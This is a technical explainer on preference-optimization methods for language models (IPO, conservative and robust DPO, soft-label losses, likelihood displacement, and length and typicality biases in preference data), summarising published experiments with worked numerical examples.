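IPO still treats the label as certain. If many annotators had labelled the 55% pair, their conflicting labels would bring its average target under IPO down to 0.05. With a single label, the target is 0.5, which is ten times too high but finite. IPO also sets the same target for every pair, so it stops the model from learning the alcohol pair more firmly than the hiking pair.

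IPO has not shown a clear advantage in experiments with language models, though one might expect it to from the theory. With Gemma-7B on UltraFeedback, Kim and colleagues measured an MT-Bench score of 6.50 for IPO, compared with 7.40 for DPO and 6.84 for the SFT model before preference training. In the film-review experiment with 40% reversed labels, IPO ended at 0.82 and DPO at 0.88.

*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares IPO and DPO on several tasks with PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model. On helpful dialogue, IPO won 91% of comparisons with a larger PaLM 2 model and DPO won 86%. On Plasma Plan, where the model writes the steps of an everyday activity such as seeing a film, IPO won 56% and DPO won 83%. Perhaps IPO's fixed target limits training too much when the SFT model could still improve a lot.

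IPO also constrains the model less than its derivation suggests. Its loss includes only the two responses in each pair, so it keeps the ratio of their probabilities near the reference model's but leaves the probabilities of other text free to change. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) reports that training on an unrelated dialogue dataset with either DPO or IPO significantly lowered scores on tests of common sense and mathematics, and attributes this to a failure of the penalty in both methods.

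### Conservative and robust DPO

A simpler change keeps the DPO loss and assumes that some fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong. Eric Mitchell, one of DPO's inventors, proposed conservative DPO in a 2023 note. It mixes the loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label:

$$L_{\text{conservative}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g)$$

This is the many-annotator loss from the start of the section with $p = 1 - \varepsilon$, so it has a finite optimum. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the gap should stop at 2.2, and with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ at 1.4. Machine-learning researchers call the technique label smoothing. It prevents runaway gaps, but 2.2 is still eleven times too large for a 55% preference, and it may be too small for a preference that everyone shares. (The target margins that Sun and colleagues set for each pair act rather like label smoothing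 that adapts to the pair.)

Chowdhury and colleagues object that conservative DPO is biased. Averaged over random label reversals, its loss does not equal the loss on clean labels, so more data will not bring the model to the same answer. Their robust DPO subtracts the opposite loss instead of adding it:

$$L_{\text{robust}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(g) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-g)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

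The label is correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and reversed with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaging over the two cases cancels the opposite-label terms and leaves exactly the DPO loss on the correct label.

Conservative DPO and robust DPO change the gradient in opposite directions. If $\sigma(-g)$ is the DPO factor, conservative DPO subtracts $\varepsilon$ from it and robust DPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. At a gap of 3 with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor is 0.047 for DPO, −0.053 for conservative DPO, and 0.172 for robust DPO. Conservative DPO is therefore narrowing the gap at this point, while robust DPO is widening it faster than DPO does. Robust DPO pushes harder toward the given label on every pair, including those with reversed labels. It works because correct labels outnumber reversed ones, so the net effect is to move the model in the right direction faster.

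In the film-review experiment, robust DPO held a mean reward of 0.99 throughout, the same as DPO on clean labels. Conservative DPO finished at 0.83, below plain DPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data, with Llama-2-7B and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, win rate improved over the SFT model by 51% with robust DPO, 46% with DPO and 39% with conservative DPO.

These results are good evidence for using robust DPO when labels on clear preferences are reversed, but it is riskier for weak preferences. On a single pair, its loss falls without limit as the gap grows, so it encourages a model that can memorize individual pairs to do so even more than DPO does. The method relies on the model averaging over many pairs, which was easy when all of them reflected the same preference about tone. Averaging also requires more data. For a simplified class of models, Chowdhury and colleagues derive that robust DPO needs roughly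 $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO needs with clean labels, or 25 times as many at a 40% error rate.

Smoothing hurt DPO but helped when Chowdhury and colleagues trained a reward model on the noisy film-review labels and then applied reinforcement learning. The mean reward was 0.78 with ordinary labels, 0.87 with smoothed labels and 0.94 with the robust loss. DPO scored 0.88 under the same noise, higher than the 0.78 from RLHF with ordinary labels, which goes against the claim that RLHF is more robust, at least in this setting.

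Both methods use one error rate for the whole dataset, although close pairs produce far more reversed labels than clear pairs do. *RE-PO*, which proposes a more recent method, criticizes standard training for treating all observed labels as equally reliable.

### Soft labels that depend on preference strength

If the dataset contains ratings, each pair can have its own target. In Margin Matching Preference Optimization (MMPO), Kim and colleagues use the rating gap $m$ to set a soft label

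$$p = \sigma(\gamma m)$$

and put it into the many-annotator loss in place of a certain winner. The optimal implicit reward gap, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, is then simply $\gamma m$, so a pair with twice the rating gap gets twice the target. The constant $\gamma$ says how many units of reward one rating point is worth, and they tuned it for accuracy on validation pairs. Equal ratings give a soft label of 0.5 and a target gap of zero.

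They trained Gemma 2B and 7B on UltraFeedback and on SHP, a set of Reddit answers in which the rating gap comes from users' votes. They also trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback. These are all small models from 2024. The table gives their MT-Bench scores.

| Model and data | SFT | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
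| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | – | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains from soft labels are small on UltraFeedback and much larger on the Reddit data. On SHP, DPO made the 7B model worse than it was before preference training, while soft labels made it better. Reddit votes are probably a noisier guide to quality than GPT-4's ratings, and Kim and colleagues sampled the pairs evenly across vote differences, so many pairs had similar vote counts.

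The UltraFeedback gains are weak evidence. When Kim and colleagues removed only the tied pairs, about 6% of the data, DPO's score on Gemma 7B fell from 7.40 to 6.93. Either ties are surprisingly valuable, or a small change to the training set can move MT-Bench scores by nearly half a point. If the latter is true, a gain of 0.13 could easily be chance. The Reddit gain of 0.74 is harder to attribute to chance.

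The clearest effect of soft labels was on confidence. Kim and colleagues measured expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence in a preference and how often it is right, on several existing preference datasets. The error was 0.198 for DPO and 0.097 for MMPO. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 73.0% to 75.6%. The gap also no longer grew sharply in the third epoch, and the MT-Bench score rose in that epoch instead of falling. Smoothing every label by the same amount, as conservative DPO does, did not produce these benefits. Conservative DPO scored 7.12 on MT-Bench with $\varepsilon$ at either 0.1 or 0.2, lower than DPO.

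*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* reports nearly the opposite result for the same loss. The researchers asked a large PaLM 2 model which of two responses was better and used its probability as the soft label $p$. One baseline, which they call conservative DPO, puts each pair's soft label into the many-annotator loss, as MMPO does. On Plasma Plan, it won 36% of comparisons with GPT-4's plans, while DPO with binary labels won 66%.

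They explain this with a toy problem in which 100 possible responses have known rewards and the training data cluster around two of them, one with a low reward. The soft-label model reproduced the preferences accurately but still peaked at the low-reward cluster. A finite target requires only a finite correction to the starting distribution, so a poor response that was very likely at the start can remain the most likely one afterwards. A system that always outputs its most likely text would then keep producing it. DPO exaggerated the gaps enough to move the peak away from the low-reward cluster.

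Their alternative keeps the soft label but moves it inside the logistic function:

$$L_{\text{geometric}} = -\log \sigma\big((2p-1)\,g\big)$$

The name comes from replacing each response's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, which amounts to multiplying the gap by $2p-1$. This factor is 0 for an even split, so a tied pair has no effect, whereas the many-annotator loss would pull its gap back to zero. At the start of training, a pair with a soft label of 0.55 pushes with a strength of 0.05, compared with 0.45 for a pair at 0.95.

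This reduces the influence of weak pairs but does not cap their gap. The push from a weak pair is small but hardly shrinks as the gap grows. If both pairs reached a gap of 3, the weak pair's push would be 0.043, nearly as large as the strong pair's 0.057. On Plasma Plan, the geometric loss won 72% of comparisons with GPT-4's plans, six points more than DPO. The same PaLM 2 model supplied the labels and judged the comparisons, which favours any method that follows its preferences closely.

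Differences in how soft the labels were may explain the conflict between the two sets of results. Kim and colleagues plot values of $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 4.4, and at 2.2 a difference of one rating point gives a soft label of 0.90. Most UltraFeedback pairs could then keep a large target gap, with smaller gaps only for the most closely rated pairs. The PaLM 2 researchers built datasets so that many labels lay between 0.7 and 0.9, which limits the target gap for those pairs to between 0.8 and 2.2. Kim and colleagues suspect that their model was underfitted after its first epoch, so soft labels can apparently slow useful learning as well as overfitting.

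One of the Plasma Plan experiments also makes binary labels look less harmful than the theory implies. The researchers removed every pair with a soft label of 0.8 or more, leaving only the weaker preferences, about half the data. DPO treated all of these as certain and won 68% of comparisons with GPT-4's plans, slightly more than the 66% it won with the full set. But the researchers had derived each binary label from the judge's own probability, so it always matched the judge's preference. When they instead took labels during training from a small reward model or from the estimates of the model being trained, DPO did worse than the geometric loss, and did especially poorly with the model's own estimates. Treating a weak preference as certain thus seems to be harmful mainly when the label may also be wrong, as is usual when one annotator judges a close pair.

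## How pairs of similar responses can lower the probability of good text

Even a correct label can do harm if the two responses are very similar. DPO training reduces the loss by widening the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and that difference can widen while both fall. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for a drop in the average log-probability of the chosen responses as the training loss decreases.

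Suppose that before training a model gives the hiking response a probability of 0.30, the stretching response 0.30, and all other responses together 0.40. (The probability of any real paragraph is tiny, but the arithmetic works the same way.) With $\beta = 0.1$, here are two possible results of training:

| | Hiking (chosen) | Stretching (rejected) | Everything else | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
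| Before training | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Result 1 | 0.545 | 0.055 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Result 2 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.58 |

In both results hiking is ten times as likely as stretching, so the implicit reward gap is 0.1 × log 10 = 0.23 and the loss is the same. But in the second result the model has become less likely to give either piece of good advice, and about half of its probability has moved to other text. The loss is the same whatever that text is. If the probability goes to a response about cycling, the advice is still good, and Razin and colleagues would call the displacement benign. If it goes to a response about drinking, they would call the displacement catastrophic.

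The logarithm makes the second result easier to reach than it looks. Cutting the rejected response's probability from 0.01 to 0.001 widens the gap as much as a tenfold rise in the chosen response's probability, which is impossible if that response starts at 0.30. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) makes a similar point about the logarithm, and adds that when the two changes in probability sum to a negative number, the lost probability shifts towards out-of-distribution responses, those unlike the training pairs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to push both probabilities to zero, and explores a different penalty for moving away from the reference model as a remedy.

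### How the rejected response pulls the chosen one down

Razin and colleagues studied the problem by having models answer in one word whether they agreed with a statement. They first fine-tuned each model on the preferred words, then ran DPO on a single random prompt. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. In Llama-3-8B, training the model to prefer "Sure" to "Yes" lowered the probability of "Sure" from 0.98 to 0.39 and raised the probabilities of "Maybe", "No" and "Never".

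Pairing opposite answers still led to displacement, but made it harmless. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, while variants such as lower-case "yes" became more likely. Razin and colleagues found similar effects with IPO, so setting a finite target for the gap does not prevent displacement.

A toy example shows how training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. A language model scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its internal state and the word's vector. Suppose these vectors have two numbers, the first for how affirmative the word is and the second for how plain it is. "No" is (−3, 1), "Never" is (−4, −1) and "Yes" is (3, 1). DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector, which is (1, 2). Moving it by this amount changes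 the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −6 and "Yes" by +5. The subtraction removes the meaning that "No" and "Never" share, which is mostly negative, and the remaining direction points slightly towards agreement.

The same thing happens with whole responses and all of a model's parameters. Let $v_w$ and $v_l$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the chosen and the rejected response. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, derive the approximate effect of one small DPO step:

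$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\|v_w\|^2 - v_w \cdot v_l\big)$$

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(v_w \cdot v_l - \|v_l\|^2\big)$$

$C$ is a positive number that includes the learning rate. Both formulas contain the product $v_w \cdot v_l$, which measures how much the gradients overlap. With the vectors for "No" and "Never" as gradients, the overlap is 11 and the squared lengths are 10 and 17, so the chosen log-probability falls by 1 and the rejected one by 6, in units of $C$. If the rejected gradient were (−1, −4), it would have the same length but an overlap of −1. The chosen log-probability would then rise by 11 and the rejected one fall by 18.

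The chosen response's probability falls only if $v_w \cdot v_l$ exceeds $\|v_w\|^2$, which requires the rejected gradient to be longer than the chosen one as well as overlap with it. If the two gradients have equal length, the chosen response's probability cannot fall, and if the responses are identical, the gradients cancel and the model does not change. If the chosen gradient is longer, both responses can become more likely. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on summaries of Reddit posts, the two log-probabilities rose and fell together, ending higher in one run and lower in another. They report that the rejected gradient is often the longer one.

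This may get worse as training goes on, because gradients of log-probability tend to be larger for unlikely text and DPO makes the rejected response less likely. That would fit a plot in *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), where the rejected log-probability falls throughout training while the chosen one rises slowly at first and then declines.

In simplified models, Yuan and colleagues prove that the overlap $v_w \cdot v_l$ grows as the two responses share more tokens. Similar meaning can have a comparable effect. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a test in which one training step on a pair also raised the probability of a third response that resembled the chosen one, while the probability of an unrelated response barely changed. Lowering the probability of the rejected response presumably also lowers the probability of responses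 similar to it, and the chosen response may be the most similar of all.

### Which pairs cause displacement

Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024), in *Smaug*, linked falling probabilities to edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. According to Yuan and colleagues' summary, the chosen response's log-probability fell during DPO when the two responses in each pair were only a few edits apart. *Smaug* proposed a loss called DPO-Positive to prevent this.

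Razin and colleagues tested edit distance against a measure of their own, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. A hidden embedding is the list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the model. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these embeddings over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected response, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This is the bracketed expression in Yuan and colleagues' first formula, with its sign reversed and embeddings in place of gradients. A high score therefore predicts that the chosen response will lose probability.

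To test the measures, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by each one and took subsets of 512 pairs at five points in the ranking, from least to most similar. They ran DPO on each subset separately and recorded how the average log-probability of its chosen responses changed. The CHES ranking matched the results perfectly, with larger falls in log-probability at higher scores and gains in the lowest-scoring subsets. Edit distance predicted almost none of the change, and the chosen responses became more likely in nearly all of its subsets. UltraFeedback mostly pairs responses from different models, so edit distance could still matter in datasets made up of near-copies.

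The CHES score partly measures length. In high-scoring pairs the rejected response was often the longer one, because most embeddings in current models point in broadly similar directions, so a longer response usually has a larger embedding sum. Some of the perfect ranking may therefore reflect length more than similar content. This agrees with the gradient formulas, in which the chosen response loses probability only if the rejected response's gradient is larger, but it makes "similarity" a slightly misleading name for what the score measures.

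Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests, but both models refused fewer. For each request, the researchers sampled two responses from the model itself and labelled a refusal as better than a compliant answer. For more than 70% of the requests, both responses were refusals, and a reward model chose the better one. The refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

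Choosing the winner at random between two responses of the same type led to similar results, so the quality of the label hardly mattered. Two refusals are about equally good for this purpose, so these pairs are weak preferences as well as similar texts. DPO on only the pairs with two refusals reduced refusals, as did DPO on only the pairs with two compliant answers.

It is less clear how much displacement matters for ordinary open-ended writing. Unlike a refusal, which has an obvious opposite, a request for advice has many good answers, and a model can lose one of them without becoming less useful. Razin and colleagues note that DPO usually improves general instruction-following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there, but they leave open where the probability goes.

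### Protecting the chosen response or removing the pair

DPO-Positive adds a penalty whenever the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With $c(y)$ as the change in log-probability since the start of training, the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[c(y_w) - c(y_l) - \lambda \max(0, -c(y_w))\big]\Big)$$

The positive number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In an example with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 5$, the chosen log-probability has risen by 5 and the rejected one has fallen by 7. There is no penalty, and the loss is 0.26, as in DPO. If they have instead fallen by 5 and 17, respectively, DPO's loss is still 0.26, but the loss with the penalty is 1.54.

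The penalty protects good text, but the model may learn little from a similar pair about which response is better. While the chosen response is below its starting level, the penalty multiplies the upward push on it by $1 + \lambda$, and because the responses overlap, some of that push also raises the rejected one. With the "No" and "Never" vectors and $\lambda = 1$, the chosen log-probability rises by 9 units and the rejected one by 5. With $\lambda = 5$, both rise by 49, so the step doesn't widen the gap between them.

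Other methods add an SFT term to the DPO loss to push up the probability of the chosen response throughout training. Yuan and colleagues suggest changing the update itself, either by scaling the chosen and rejected gradients to the same length or by restricting the loss to a subset of tokens. With gradients of equal length, a small step could no longer lower the probability of the chosen response.

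Filtering out pairs of similar responses avoids the problem. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, and DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term while training on the full set also prevented the drop, but it raised refusal rates by less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well as keeping 5%, but beyond that, displacement reduced refusals again. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have low scores, so simply dropping pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers might have worked nearly as well.

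Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) present ComPO in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*. The method aims to learn from similar pairs without computing a preference gradient on them. It makes many small random changes to the model's output layer and checks whether each one raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. It then moves the model towards the changes that do both and away from the others. In a check on one pair with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chosen log-probability rose from −46.76 to −46.73 and the rejected one fell from −47.41 to −47.52, as intended. A result on one pair is little evidence of how the method affects a whole dataset.

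ComPO's gains in generated text are uncertain. In the main comparison, Mistral-7B-Instruct has a length-controlled win rate of 26.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with ComPO and 24.1% with DPO. But a later table lists 26.2% as the best of five runs, with a mean of 25.0% and a standard deviation of 0.9, so the average gain over DPO is about one standard deviation. On Arena-Hard, the same model scored 10.5% with ComPO and 14.4% with DPO.

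### Reducing the weight of shared words

Li, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, keep the pair but reduce the influence of what its responses have in common. They argue that when a word occurs in both responses, DPO raises its probability in one and lowers it in the other, and that these changes nearly cancel if the contexts are similar. By this argument, training on shared words is largely wasted, which is a milder problem than a fall in the chosen response's probability.

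Their method, AAO, compares each token with the tokens of the other response and gives it a similarity score $S$ based on the closest match. Tokens scoring above an upper threshold get a weight of $(1-S)^2$, so an exact match has a weight near zero. Tokens scoring below a lower threshold get a weight of $1+S$, and those in between keep a weight of 1. A small added network sets the thresholds during training.

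Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B models on UltraFeedback. On the base Llama model, AAO scored 28.4% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 41.0% on Arena-Hard, compared with 22.5% and 26.0% for DPO. The gain on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 was smaller for the instruction-tuned Llama model, where AAO scored 48.1% and DPO scored 45.9%. Random token weights reduced the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score on all four models, so the choice of tokens seems to matter.

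It is harder to say whether AAO works for the proposed reason. Its training also includes an auxiliary loss that encourages a higher log-probability for the chosen response, much like an SFT term, and this could account for part of the gain. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not track the gradients of shared content. The method also compares tokens by embeddings that ignore context. "Stress causes poor sleep" and "poor sleep causes stress" make different claims with the same words, so nearly all of their tokens would get a weight close to zero.

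### Similar wording and similar quality

A weak preference and a pair of similar texts are different things. Two poems can have no line in common and be equally good, while two proofs can match word for word except for one fatal step. Pang and colleagues print some of the pairs with the largest and smallest rating gaps in UltraFeedback, and these cover all four combinations:

| | Similar wording | Different wording |
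|---|---|---|
| **Small rating gap** | "INFUSE a few more ideas into" and "INFUSE a few more ideas to" the session, rated 8 and 8 | To "How have you been?", one response explains that an AI has no feelings and the other says it is well, rated 7 and 7 |
| **Large rating gap** | Asked how many chloroplasts hyenas have, both responses define chloroplasts in similar words, but one says animals have none and the other says about 100, rated 10 and 2 | Told to respond with "OK", one response does so and the other offers help, rated 10 and 2 |

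Overlapping gradients are a concern mainly for pairs of similar responses (the left-hand column), whatever their rating gap. Weak preferences (the top row) have unreliable labels, however similar the responses are.

Pang and colleagues also checked whether responses with similar ratings are similar in content, using a separate model to turn each UltraFeedback response into an embedding. Pairs with small rating gaps tended to have embeddings that were further apart. Pang and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suspect the embedding model is at fault. But the pattern could also be real, because open-ended prompts allow very different answers of equal merit, while a right and a wrong answer to a factual question often share most of their words.

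Chen and colleagues use another definition of "close", selecting pairs whose responses differ in log-probability by at most 3 under the reference model. Two long texts can meet that condition without sharing a sentence. Removing these pairs before DPO changed the length-controlled win rate by at most 0.33 points on four models. They conclude that the log-probability difference is an imperfect guide to which pairs are ambiguous.

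Despite their own finding about embedding distance, Pang and colleagues suggest that pairs with small rating gaps harm DPO through likelihood displacement. They measured the harm by win rate and plotted training loss, reward accuracy and reward margins for pairs of different difficulty. None of these shows whether the chosen responses lost probability. Testing the explanation would require recording that probability for pairs with the same rating gap but different similarity.

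Pang and colleagues compared several remedies for displacement on Llama-3-8B, and all of them scored below plain DPO on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. DPO scored 9.4%, DPO-Positive 4.5% and DPO with an SFT term 4.3%. Filtering by CHES score gave 8.1% when they kept 90% of the pairs and 6.2% when they kept half. If displacement were the main problem in this dataset, at least one remedy should have helped. The comparison is not quite even, because the plain DPO model was a published checkpoint and they trained the others themselves, perhaps with less tuning.

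Their own method, which uses SFT on the weakest pairs, reached 14.4% when it selected those pairs by rating gap and 8.8% when it selected them by embedding distance. This suggests that similar quality matters more than similar text, although the embedding-distance run also used a learning rate ten times lower.

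## How weak preferences teach length, style and sameness

Random label errors tend to cancel out over many pairs, but annotators' shared habits do not. If annotators who see little difference between two pieces of advice usually choose the longer one, the model learns from those pairs that longer is better, and adding more of them reinforces the bias.

The Bradley–Terry model can include such a habit if we split the annotator's reward into two parts:

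$$r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b(x, y)$$

A response has true quality $q$ and a bias $b$, which is extra reward for something like length, formatting or familiar wording. The probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is $\sigma(\Delta q + \Delta b)$, where $\Delta$ is A's value minus B's. Most annotators will prefer the worse response whenever the bias towards it is larger than the quality gap.

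Suppose the longer response gets a bonus of 0.5, and the longer response is the better one in half of all pairs.

| Quality gap | Longer response wins when it is better | Longer response wins when it is worse | Labels matched by always choosing the longer | Labels matched by always choosing the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 67% | 57% | 62% | 55% |
| 1 | 82% | 38% | 60% | 72% |
| 2 | 92% | 18% | 55% | 87% |
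| 4 | 99% | 3% | 51% | 98% |

At a quality gap of 0.2, most annotators choose the longer response even when it is worse, so most of a thousand labels on such a pair would almost certainly favor the worse response. Length also predicts the labels on these pairs better than quality does. A model that trains mainly on close pairs can therefore reduce its loss more by learning to favor longer responses than by learning what makes advice good. On pairs with a gap of 2 or more, length is nearly useless for predicting the labels.

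### From a small difference in style to a large one

Preference training can exaggerate a stylistic difference far beyond anything in the data. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold section headings and the rejected one had two. The average number of headings per answer rose from 5.9 before training to 81.1 afterwards, with the model turning nearly every word into a heading.

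Two control runs show that the one-heading difference was responsible. The average number of headings fell to 1.1 when the chosen response had two headings and the rejected one had three, and stayed at 6.1 when both had three. SFT on the three-heading responses lowered the average to 4.4, because SFT teaches the model to copy the number of headings it sees. DPO teaches it only that more headings are better, and the loss doesn't specify how many are enough.

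In this experiment, every pair favoured more headings. A real formatting bias might determine 55 labels in 100, so its effect should be much weaker. But it would favour the same style across thousands of unrelated prompts, which would make it easy for a model to learn.

### Longer answers after DPO

Answers often become much longer after DPO. In *MWPO*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured answer length on AlpacaEval 2 for four models. After DPO on UltraFeedback, answers were 88% longer than the SFT model's for Mistral-7B, 82% for Llama-3.2-3B and 69% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers became 2% shorter. That model had already been instruction-tuned, and its training pairs came from a different dataset.

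Some researchers blame the DPO loss itself for the extra length, but Xu and colleagues found evidence that the data matter more. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on a dataset in which the chosen responses were generally shorter than the rejected ones, then again with the labels reversed. The average answer length started at 254, fell by 112 with the original labels and rose by 115 with the reversed ones. If the loss itself strongly increased length, the two changes should have differed more.

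It is harder to say how much of the preference for longer answers in preference data is bias, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers built outputs of different quality, and the longer output was the better one in 99.3% of the comparisons. Human annotators chose the better output only 66.9% of the time, so they were not just choosing the longer one. A larger difference in length also did not make them significantly more likely to choose the longer output. The researchers then reversed the lengths and had annotators judge pairs again, but *JudgmentBench* warns that even this test cannot separate length bias from quality, since rewriting an answer to a new length may change what it contains.

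In medicine, length and quality are easier to tell apart. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the winning answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, but preference was negatively associated with safety ratings. The paper concludes that annotators often see longer answers as superior even when they are no safer. For general chat, *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing chatbots, warns that longer, more confident or emoji-filled answers may win over answers with equally good information, but it does not measure this effect.

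Model annotators may have a similar bias. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that when the options differed only subtly, their length often outweighed the visual evidence. This fits the idea that length matters most when the real difference is small, although choosing between captions is a different task from rating two pieces of advice.

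### Weighting pairs by strength and length

Xu and colleagues try to correct for weak preferences and length bias together. Their method, MWPO, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight made of two parts:

$$w = \sigma(g)^{\alpha}\; \sigma\big(\lambda\,(|y_l| - |y_w|)\big)^{1-\alpha}$$

The first part grows with the implicit reward gap $g$, so pairs that the model already ranks confidently count for more. The second depends on the lengths $|y_w|$ and $|y_l|$ of the chosen and rejected responses, and shrinks when the chosen one is longer. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, balances the two parts, and $\lambda$ is 0.01 in the main experiments.

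Suppose two pairs have the same implicit gap, but the chosen response is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one in the first pair and 200 tokens shorter in the second. The length part is $\sigma(-2) = 0.12$ for the first pair and $\sigma(2) = 0.88$ for the second. With $\alpha = 0.6$, one of the values Xu and colleagues tried, the second pair gets 2.2 times the weight of the first. MWPO brings the average closer to balanced by giving more weight to pairs that favour brevity, though it does not remove the preference for long answers from any single pair.

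On Mistral-7B, MWPO had a length-controlled win rate of 23.8%, against 15.1% for DPO, and its answers were 9% shorter. But another weighting method, WPO, reached 23.5% without any length term. The length term is also easy to overdo. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, raising $\lambda$ from 0.01 to 0.05 cut the average answer length from 1,656 to 227 and the win rate from 12.9% to 1.7%.

The two parts also have opposite effects on answer length. Using only the length part made Mistral's answers more than 20% shorter than DPO did. Using only the strength part raised the win rate but made the answers longer than DPO did, and they grew even longer as Xu and colleagues gave that part more influence. In their data, pairs with a large implicit gap tended to have a much longer chosen response.

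This seems to contradict the table at the start of the section, where length bias is clearest in weak pairs. The difference may come from how Xu and colleagues measure strength. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so a longer response has more terms that can add to its reward, and a model with a learned length bias will give long winners a large reward gap. A pair can then look strong partly because its winner is long. Giving such pairs more weight would strengthen the length bias, even if human annotators considered the two responses equally good.

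For a cleaner comparison, one could take pairs with small rating gaps and pairs with large ones, match the two sets for length difference, train a separate model on each, and compare the length of the models' answers. Xu and colleagues did not divide their data this way, so we cannot tell from their results whether weak pairs contribute more than strong ones to longer answers.

### Typicality bias

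Annotators may also prefer text that feels familiar. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to judge text as more truthful when it is easy to process. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tendencies create a "typicality bias" in preference data, which makes language models repeat themselves.

They measure how typical a response is by its log-probability under a base model, one that has learned to predict text but has had no SFT or preference training. The annotator's reward then becomes

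$$r(x, y) = q(x, y) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\alpha$ now stands for the strength of the typicality bias. Their equation also has a noise term, but it depends only on the prompt and cancels in any comparison.

To estimate $\alpha$, they took 6,874 pairs of responses with the same correctness score from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings, and checked whether the more typical response tended to have the higher helpfulness score. It did, with an estimated $\alpha$ of 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 using GLM 4.5. Each additional standard deviation of difference in typicality multiplied the odds of winning by 1.42 to 1.47, so a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival would win about 59% of the time.

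The estimate probably reflects some real differences in quality. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organized, and a base model may well assign the clearer one a higher probability. In a second test, five base models assigned the preferred response the higher probability in about 52% to 62% of pairs from four preference datasets. That test did not match the responses for quality, so it is weaker evidence of bias.

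The bias also seems to be present in strong pairs, where differences in quality can more easily outweigh it. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, $\alpha$ was slightly lower, at 0.46 to 0.49. But responses in the full set differed more in typicality, so one standard deviation multiplied the odds of being preferred by about 1.8.

### How typicality reduces variety

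The effect on the trained model follows from the exact solution for the best model under RLHF and DPO. With the biased reward in that solution, the reference log-probability appears twice, once on its own and once multiplied by $\alpha/\beta$. Collecting the two terms and taking exponentials gives

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{q(x, y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

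If several responses have equal true quality, the exponential factor is the same for all of them, so only $\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\gamma}$ affects their relative probabilities. Any positive bias makes $\gamma$ greater than 1, which favours the responses that were already most likely.

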